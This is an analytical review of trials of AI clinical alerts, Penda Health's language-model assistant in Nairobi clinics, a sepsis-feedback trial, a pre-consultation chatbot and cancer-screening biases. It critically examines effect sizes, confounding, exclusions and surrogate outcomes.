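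Sensible Medicine also objects that the researchers counted only deaths in hospital. Patients who went home and died there before day 90 counted as survivors, and stays were slightly shorter with the alert (a median of 3.7 days against 3.9).

Some secondary results suggest harm. After adjustment, the alert was associated with 24% higher odds of an emergency call for resuscitation, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. The critics attribute the harms to overtreatment. Another possible explanation is that the adjustment didn't fully account for how ill the later patients were, in which case it would also have understated the survival benefit.

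### Nurses' worries as data

When nurses are uneasy about a patient, they check more often and at unusual times, sometimes before the vital signs change. The CONCERN early warning system uses a machine-learning model to read these patterns in the charts and gives the care team an hourly risk score in green, yellow or red. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN identified deteriorating patients nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. It deliberately uses signs of clinicians' suspicion, which critics consider a flaw in Epic's sepsis model, to alert doctors to nurses' concerns.

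Hospital deaths fell by 0.4 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 250 patients by NEJM Journal Watch's calculation. Stays were about a tenth shorter, according to Liu's summary for the emergency medicine site JournalFeed. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% (interval 9% to 43%). Liu, who is enthusiastic about the system, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they install it.

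The rise in unplanned transfers to intensive care is hard to interpret. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. If doctors moved patients in time to save them, the extra transfers were how the system worked. If they also moved many patients who would have recovered on the ward, those transfers were unnecessary and could delay care for others when intensive care is full.

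CONCERN has a stronger design than SCREEN because it compared units with and without the system over the same year. But staff knew which units had the score, and the researchers counted only deaths in hospital, while patients in units with the system had shorter stays. If some very ill patients left earlier for a hospice or for home, the in-hospital death rate would fall without anyone living longer. Following up patients in death registers would show whether this explains the result.

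### An electrocardiogram that predicts death

Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a patient's risk of dying. They randomised which patients' doctors would see the result. For those patients, the doctor received a warning if the risk was above a threshold that about a tenth of hospital patients exceed. The warning ended, "Please intensively attend to the patient’s conditions" (quoted in The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*). Topol noted in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this trial had deaths as the primary endpoint.

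The 0.7 percentage point reduction means about one death prevented for every 140 patients. The upper end of the interval, a hazard ratio of 0.99, is just below 1, which would mean no effect. If the two groups were about the same size, about 55 fewer patients died in the alert group, and about five more deaths there would have made the result non-significant. The same 39 physicians looked after both groups, so contamination may have hidden part of the benefit.

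Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* lists this as a limitation, but it is expected, since only those patients triggered a warning. The software scored both trial groups the same way, so the comparison within this subgroup is also fair.

The cause of the benefit is less clear. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. With around 800 high-risk patients per group, that is about two deaths against 19, and an alert is unlikely to prevent nine in ten cardiac deaths. The fall in cardiac deaths can't explain the whole result either. If all the benefit went to the tenth of patients with high scores, their death rate fell by about seven percentage points, and cardiac deaths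 account for only 2.2 of them. In the control group, high scores also predicted death from sepsis and cancer. The software may mostly identify very ill people, whom doctors then watch more closely. High-risk patients in the alert group did receive more intensive care.

Thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. No independent group seems to have repeated the trial by December 2026. The team has run related trials, including one of electrocardiogram software that recognises heart attacks. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, that software cut the median time from arrival in the emergency department to the opening of the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. This is a process measure, but minutes matter in treating a heart attack.

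### A kidney alert and an unexplained excess of deaths

Acute kidney injury seems well suited to an alert. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms at first, though it raises blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven group. When a doctor or other prescriber opened the chart of a patient in the alert group, a pop-up reported the kidney injury and offered a list of tests. It reappeared each time that prescriber opened the chart until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. For control patients, the software recorded alerts without showing them.

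Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the control group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). For patients in the alert group, clinicians recorded kidney injury more often (70% against 63%) and ordered slightly more intravenous fluids and urine tests, but they consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

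The surprise came when Wilson and colleagues separated the hospitals:

| | Alert: deaths | No alert: deaths | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals (765 patients) | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching hospitals (5,265 patients) | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

Subgroup results like this deserve suspicion because patients can be divided in so many ways. If an alert has no effect and researchers test 20 independent subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant effect at the usual 5% level. This result is harder to dismiss for several reasons. The outcome is death, which leaves no room for misjudgement. Wilson and colleagues added a test for differences between hospitals to the protocol before the alert went live at either non-teaching hospital. They tested directly whether the effect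 differed between teaching and non-teaching hospitals, rather than comparing its significance in each, and the difference had a P value of 0.001. The death rate in the control group also matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so the result was not simply due to an unusually low death rate among the controls.

But the protocol called for a comparison of all six hospitals, which gave a borderline P value of 0.05. The researchers chose the split into teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the data. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and a split chosen to fit the results will tend to have a low P value. There were about 27 more deaths than expected in the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer in the teaching hospitals. The excess is no better as proof of harm than the shortfall is as proof of benefit, and chance could have produced both by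 distributing the same deaths unevenly.

There is also no good explanation of how the alert could have caused deaths. Dialysis and worsening kidney injury did not account for the difference, and Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, medicines, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not either. Adjusting for the patients' condition at the start lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31), so some of the excess came from sicker patients in the alert group.

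The true harm is therefore probably smaller than 82% and may be zero. The researchers call the finding hypothesis-generating, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". Their data don't support the second claim that firmly. The finding is still a good reason for small hospitals to track deaths when they switch on such an alert, particularly since the trial found no overall benefit.

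NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, asks whether recognising mild kidney injury earlier matters, or whether doctors lack the means to protect the kidneys. A British stepped-wedge trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, which Wilson and colleagues cite, combined an alert with other changes to care. Hospital stays were shorter, but deaths did not fall.

### Pooled results

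Systematic reviews collect all the trials that meet set criteria, which guards against judging a field by its best-known successes. Three reviews from 2026 cover alerts and related tools:

| Review | Care processes | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive care, 10 randomised trials | Eight trials improved at least one measure | Two trials reported lower mortality |
| Internal medicine, six randomised trials and three other studies | Consistent improvement, such as faster antibiotics | Four studies reported lower mortality, three of them not randomised |
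| Cardiovascular care, 31 randomised trials | No clear rise in heart failure diagnoses from AI-read electrocardiograms: relative risk 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) | Fewer major cardiac events with AI that interprets heart images: relative risk 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) |

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Only five tested AI, and the rest tested conventional decision support. Two of the ten found a significant reduction in deaths. If none of the tools affected deaths, the chance of two or more such results would be about 2.5%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Unpublished trials that found no reduction would make luck more likely. The other eight trials may have been too small to detect a reduction.

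The cardiovascular review by researchers at Imperial College London, Oxford and elsewhere covers trials found up to April 2026, with 1.69 million patients. Of these patients, 92% were in a single British trial of AI stethoscopes in general practice, which found no increase in new heart failure diagnoses (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02). The review's 26% reduction in major cardiac events comes from software that helps doctors interpret images, so it isn't evidence for ward alerts. Phone-based programmes lowered systolic blood pressure, a surrogate outcome, by about 3 mm Hg but had no clear effect on diastolic pressure or weight. The reviewers rate the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low.

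One of the trials in that review shows how a prediction can help when it leads straight to treatment, without a nurse having to notice a message or a doctor having to decide what it means. Doctors treat persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by destroying small areas of heart tissue. In 357 patients, software that identified which extra areas to treat cut the rate of recurrence by 70% over 12 months (hazard ratio 0.30).

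### Which alerts helped

Alerts seem more likely to help when the condition is treatable, the message recommends a clear action and someone is free to act. The kidney alert fell short on all three. It flagged a condition with no proven treatment, offered optional tests without advice specific to the patient, and did not include nurses or pharmacists. The alerts were also frequent, with the software generating 226,316 for 6,030 patients, including silent ones.

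*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a small sepsis trial in one US emergency department, where a machine-learning system flagged patients and automatically notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

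Who receives an alert may matter as much as how accurate it is. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of 19,116 patients in which the alerts were highly specific for transfers to intensive care and deaths. The alerts went to a nurse manager, and patient outcomes did not improve. In a staggered rollout across 19 US hospitals, nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores, and deaths after an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that did not yet have the system. The order of the rollout was not randomised.

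The electrocardiogram warning only advised close attention and CONCERN only displayed a colour, yet both trials reported fewer deaths. Perhaps a doctor who goes to look at a very ill patient can usually find something to treat. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested an alert that went straight to a rapid response team, but found almost no difference in transfers to intensive care (17.8% of patients with the alert and 18.2% without). However, the trial had only 571 patients and could reliably have detected only a fall to about 10%.

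The evidence is strongest for having staff who can respond and weakest for a precisely worded instruction. But people noticed this pattern, like the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals, after seeing the results, and the alerts differ in many other ways. More trials are on the way, including a stepped-wedge trial in South Korean hospitals described in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Several of the paper's authors work for the medical AI company VUNO. A more direct test of whether staffing matters would run the same model on every ward and randomly assign its alerts to either the busy ward team or a nurse whose only job is to answer them.

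## Language-model assistants in clinics: a pilot and a trial compared

Hospital alerts usually warn about one kind of danger, but an assistant built on a language model can comment on almost any decision in a consultation, from a missing temperature reading to the choice of antibiotic. That makes it harder to say in advance which patients it should help. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested such an assistant twice in the first seven months of 2025. Both studies randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it. Both found better clinical notes with the assistant, but neither found a clear difference in patient outcomes.

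### AI Consult

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and often no doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built its assistant, AI Consult, to check the officers' work. The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

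The version in both studies runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the medical history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and information about Penda's clinics. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may click. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

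OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnoses.

The advice can also be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used the first version. Physicians who reviewed them found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. Clinicians' revisions completely removed an existing risk in 118 records, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of records. Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from the first version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about one in 3,000, so the two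 sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

### The pilot

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it in silent mode for the rest. Penda treated this as quality improvement, but the method amounts to a cluster-randomised trial. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. Penda used the first month to fix faults and let clinicians get used to the tool. From March, Penda also coached them, told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved, and praised those who used the tool well.

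The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page gives 20,859 visits with the tool where the paper gives 20,589, so two swapped digits seem to explain the difference. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table shows the results from March onwards, with error rates calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

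| Errors that physicians found in the notes | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, so confounding is much less of a worry here than in the TREWS study. The weak point is the outcome, which was whether patients said in a call eight days after the visit that they were not feeling better. Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better. With the tool, the figure was 3.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.23). Only 39% of patients answered the call.

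How patients felt may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given a medicine that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the pilot, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software, running hidden from the clinician, had raised several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen levels died in the group with the tool, during the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but it's unclear whether the clinician saw the message. Penda thought correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. Two deaths are too few to compare death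 rates, but patients like these may have the most to gain from such a tool, and they seem to be rare in primary care.

### The trial

The trial began four days after the pilot ended. It randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

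The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event from a summary that left out the patient's group and the software's advice. A patient who ended up in hospital could therefore count as a treatment failure even if the notes were good.

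| | Pilot | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with and without AI Consult | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Patients or visits analysed | 39,579 | 9,347 |
| Coaching to use the tool | Yes, from March | None |
| Main outcome | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Patients whom staff reached afterwards | 39% | 99% |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Treatment failure in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without |

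Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. The crude odds ratio is 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, it is 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning lower odds with the tool. Neither result is statistically significant.

### Why the adjustment reversed the result

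Randomising 103 clinicians across 16 clinics leaves about six per clinic, so by chance one clinic can end up with mostly AI users and another with hardly any. The pilot avoided this by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. The trial apparently did not, and its groups were badly unbalanced across clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. The eight clinics with more control patients than AI-group patients treated 68% of all control patients but only 30% of the AI group.

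This imbalance distorts the comparison if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker or poorer. The table gives an invented example of two clinics where the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each.

| | Control patients | Control failures | AI patients | AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3,200 | 32 (1.0%) | 1,600 | 12 (0.75%) |
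| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,600 | 64 (4.0%) | 3,200 | 96 (3.0%) |
| Both | 4,800 | 96 (2.0%) | 4,800 | 108 (2.25%) |

The tool helps at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because two-thirds of its patients went to the clinic with sicker patients. This is called Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each clinic and each clinical officer a separate baseline failure rate, so it mostly compares patients in similar circumstances. The model also keeps a few very busy clinicians from dominating the result.

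For the imbalance to turn a 23% benefit into a slightly worse crude rate, the AI-heavy clinics would need a failure rate of about 3.5% without the tool, and the others about 1.3%, based on the split between the two sets of eight clinics. That gap is large for clinics in one network but possible, and differences between individual clinicians could account for part of it. Readers can't check because the paper's tables list each clinic's patient count but not its treatment failures. The researchers plan to release the patient-level data.

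The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since it was the main analysis and the imbalance is clear. But it depends on a statistical model and is easy to misread. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and readers would be unlikely to guess from it that there were eight more failures with the tool than without it.

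### Better notes, similar outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel rate the notes from 2,000 visits, and the results agreed with the pilot's. The odds that physicians judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. One reason these better ratings did not lead to a detectable benefit is that the raters saw only a record that the software had helped to write.

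Suppose clinicians examine the chest properly in 60 of every 100 patients with a cough. They write down the findings for 40 of those 60 without the tool and for 50 with it. Someone who reads only the notes will count 60 inadequate examinations per 100 patients without the tool and 50 with it, a 17% reduction, although the care was the same in both cases.

Several details suggest that this happened to some extent. The pilot's largest improvement was in history-taking, which depends heavily on what clinicians write down. By the end of the pilot, a typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. When Korom and colleagues used language models instead of physicians to rate the notes, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22% with GPT-4.1 and 19% with another OpenAI model, o3. They suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less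 reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes until they passed one OpenAI model's checks, and then another OpenAI model graded them.

Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement wouldn't systematically favour either group and would tend to hide a real improvement, but a preference for fuller notes would consistently favour the AI group.

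In the trial, the researchers also checked some specific decisions, which hardly changed. Of patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the tool (4.7% against 5.5%), and malnutrition care was not clearly better. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. There were also signs of real changes. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and in the pilot, clinicians with the tool spent a median of three minutes longer on each visit.

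Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%.

The trial had no coaching, and the pilot suggests that coaching matters. In the pilot's first month, clinicians with the tool left about as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Treatment errors fell by only 4% (interval from a 3% rise to an 11% fall). After coaching began, unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits with the tool and stayed near 40% without it.

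The trial drew on the same network of about 100 clinicians as the pilot, so some control clinicians had probably just used AI Consult for 11 weeks. In the pilot, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access to it. They seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes, and any who then joined the control group would have kept that knowledge. A configuration error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

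Most patients recover whatever the clinician does. About 60% of those in the trial had an infection or fever, and treatment failed for only 2%. Even if treatment errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of errors, as in the pilot, the failure rate would fall only to about 1.75%. The tool could do better only if it mostly prevented the more dangerous errors.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They partly blame the trial's limited precision on a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control group's rate was 2%, as they had planned for. The precision was limited because they assumed too large a benefit. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.75%, with the trial's allowance for clustering, would take about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave NPR the same number for a trial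 that could detect a meaningful difference.

Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. A clinical officer told NPR that she thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, he might well have got over the cold within 14 days and been counted as a success. Untreated high blood pressure could also take years to do harm.

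### Missing patients and exclusions

The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These numbers are small relative to 9,347 patients but large relative to the 102 and 94 treatment failures. The table shows how the result would change under different assumptions about the missing patients. The last column multiplies the published adjusted odds ratio by the factor by which the crude odds ratio changes, a rough substitute for rerunning the model.

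| Assumption about the missing patients | Failures with AI Consult | Failures without it | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| One in five failed in both groups | 114 (2.4%) | 100 (2.1%) | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| All failed in both groups | 163 (3.4%) | 123 (2.6%) | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| All failed with AI Consult, none without | 163 (3.4%) | 94 (2.0%) | 1.73 | 1.24 |
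| None failed with AI Consult, all without | 102 (2.1%) | 123 (2.6%) | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The extreme assumptions in the last two rows could turn the result into clear harm or clear benefit, but they are very unlikely. For the adjusted odds ratio to reach 1, about half of the 61 missing AI patients and none of the 29 missing controls would have to have failed. The second row assumes a failure rate ten times the usual one, and the estimate barely changes. The uneven loss of patients is still odd, because the callers did not know which group each patient was in. The two groups came from different clinics, and patients of some clinics may have been harder to reach by phone.

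Exclusions are a bigger concern. The researchers removed 1,143 (11%) of the 10,591 eligible patients who had agreed to take part, for reasons other than withdrawal or loss of contact. Half of these (570) had seen a clinician outside the trial and so belonged to neither group, and 13 had no matching medical record. But 306 had seen clinicians from both groups, and 254 had seen several clinicians from the same group.

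Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat, although it leaves out these 560 patients. Patients see a second clinician because of a shift change, but also because they come back for a review or the first clinician wants help, so the 560 may have been sicker than average. If treatment failed for 10% of them, the analysis left out 56 failures, seven times the difference in failures between the groups. The 254 were split almost evenly between the groups (130 and 124), which is reassuring. The researchers could have analysed each of the 306 in the group of the first clinician they saw.

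### How much benefit is still possible

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult was safe, that it did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The evidence for a small benefit is that most of this range favours the tool, and that adjusting more fully for patients' age, diagnosis and other factors gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

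The researchers add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model assumes that the clinics resemble one another and pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Most of the estimates would therefore favour the tool even if the raw results were mixed.

A small benefit would be worth having because the model costs only about four cents per patient. If it does prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, each failure prevented costs $8, not counting software development, training or clinicians' time. Across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, it would prevent about 2,000 failures.

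The benefit might be larger or smaller at other clinics. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and an earlier rule-based system had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%, so there was less left to improve. But Penda also has unusually good digital records and staff who spent months adapting the tool, and a clinic without these might benefit less.

The claim of safety calls for more caution than the claim of benefit. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and the panel attributed none of these events to the tool. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds of such events. The researchers acknowledge that the trial could not detect rare harms.

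### A sepsis measure that improved on paper

McKinney and colleagues point out that deaths are harder to attribute to a language model than outcomes closer to its use. Some of the researchers who developed the COMPOSER sepsis alert in San Diego have since run a trial with a process measure as its main outcome. The trial, reported in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a language model could improve compliance with SEP-1, a US government measure of sepsis care that affects Medicare payments to hospitals. Checking one patient's record against SEP-1 takes 63 steps.

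The researchers randomised 66 emergency physicians. In the intervention group, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked the record of each sepsis patient at discharge. The physician then got an email with either congratulations or an explanation of what had gone wrong and how to improve the care or the documentation. Control physicians got feedback only on the few cases the hospital sends to the government, and usually three or four months later. The model's feedback came when the patient was leaving, so it could help only the physician's later patients.

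| | Feedback from the language model | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Met the SEP-1 measure | 145 of 175 (82.9%) | 82 of 117 (70.1%) |
| Missed the fluids item | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 16 of 121 (13.2%) |
| Got the full volume of fluid, among patients for whom it was recorded | 54 of 73 (74.0%) | 38 of 57 (66.7%) |
| Went to intensive care | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 25 of 121 (20.7%) |
| Died within 30 days | 25 of 180 (13.9%) | 13 of 121 (10.7%) |

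Compliance was 13 percentage points higher with the model's feedback (interval 2.5 to 23.4), and the fluids item accounts for most of the difference. SEP-1 requires a large volume of intravenous fluid unless the physician records a reason for giving less, such as heart failure. Slightly more patients in the feedback group got the full volume, but that difference could be due to chance. Boussina and colleagues say the higher score may reflect better documentation of exceptions rather than different care.

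The trial was too small to show whether the feedback affected deaths. The odds ratio for death was 1.34 (0.65 to 2.77), so the odds could be a third lower with the feedback or almost three times as high. Even a real improvement in compliance might not save lives. The researchers cite a systematic review that found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking compliance with SEP-1 to survival. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports another study in which patients whose care did not comply tended to be older and have more complicated illnesses. After adjustment for these differences, compliance no longer predicted survival.

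Patient selection may also have affected the analysis, which included 180 patients in the intervention group and 121 in the control group. A physician who reviewed the trial for McMaster University's KT+ service noted that the emergency physicians knew their group, which could have influenced which patients they included. Much of the gap arose because the intervention group had more physicians. After some physicians changed jobs and others turned out to have no eligible patients, 30 remained in the intervention group and 23 in the control group, with about six and five patients each. But whether a physician had an eligible patient depended partly on whether he or she recorded a diagnosis of sepsis, so the feedback itself may have affected these numbers.

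### A chatbot before the consultation

Other trials have tested language models that talk to patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go to a specialist without seeing a general doctor. PreA asks the patient about symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then writes a report for the specialist with a likely diagnosis and suggested tests. The researchers randomised patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed results from 2,069 of them.

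Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 29%. Patients who had used PreA found it easier to communicate with the specialist (4.0 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). Specialists rated the PreA reports 3.7 for coordinating care, against 1.7 for the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Adding help from staff made no difference.

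Tao and colleagues also report that participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for doctors outside the trial. The researchers matched the doctors by specialty, rank and shift, but participation wasn't randomized, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between doctors who were keen to use the assistant and those who weren't.

The researchers tested whether a computer could tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA, to check whether the specialists were copying the chatbot. The computer did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that the doctors kept thinking for themselves. Since patients' care seems to have changed little, a large effect on their health is also unlikely. PreA could still help by freeing specialists' time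 for other patients, or do harm if a doctor with only three minutes misses something a longer conversation would have brought out. The trial measured time and satisfaction and did not follow patients' health afterwards.

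## AI in cancer screening: detection, overdiagnosis and later outcomes

Screening programmes examine hundreds of thousands of healthy people and often record who later develops cancer, so they can support much larger studies of AI than most clinics can. Most of these studies measure how many cancers, or growths that might become cancers, doctors find. This is a surrogate outcome for patient benefit, and doctors can find more cancers without anyone living longer.

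### Earlier diagnosis without longer life

Lead time is the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. For example, a woman might have a breast cancer that would cause a lump at 67 and kill her at 70. If a mammogram (breast X-ray) finds the cancer at 63 but treatment works no better at that stage, she still dies at 70. Her survival after diagnosis rises from three years to seven, so she now counts as a five-year survivor, but she has only learned of the cancer four years earlier.

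Length bias arises because slow-growing cancers stay detectable for longer, so screening finds a disproportionate number of them. In a hypothetical population, 100 slow and 100 fast cancers become visible on mammograms each year. Slow cancers stay visible for four years before causing symptoms and fast ones for one year, so on the day of a screening round there are 400 slow cancers and 100 fast ones to find. If 10% of women with slow cancers and 50% of women with fast ones die whatever doctors do, 90 of these 500 women (18%) die. Another 100 fast cancers appear and cause symptoms before the next round two years later, and 50 of those women (50%) die. Women with screen-detected cancers therefore seem to do far better, although screening has saved nobody.

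Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. Among 10,000 women followed for 20 years, doctors might diagnose 400 breast cancers, and 80 of the women might die of the disease. If doctors using more sensitive software diagnosed 440 cancers and 80 women still died, the death rate among diagnosed women would fall from 20% to about 18%, as in the earlier sepsis example. The 40 additional women would have had surgery, radiotherapy or years of drugs without benefit.

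Researchers can avoid all three errors by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening instead of among those diagnosed. Measuring overdiagnosis is harder. A more sensitive test finds extra cancers at first because it finds some that would otherwise have been found later. If those are the only extra cancers, doctors will find correspondingly fewer in later years. If the excess never disappears, it consists of overdiagnosed cancers. Distinguishing these cases takes years, and the comparison group must not switch to the new test in the meantime.

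### When a surrogate can be trusted

Few researchers can run a trial large and long enough to measure whether AI screening reduces deaths. If AI lowered breast cancer deaths over ten years from 3 to 2.85 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about two million women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most trials therefore have to rely on a surrogate outcome, and some surrogates predict deaths much better than others.

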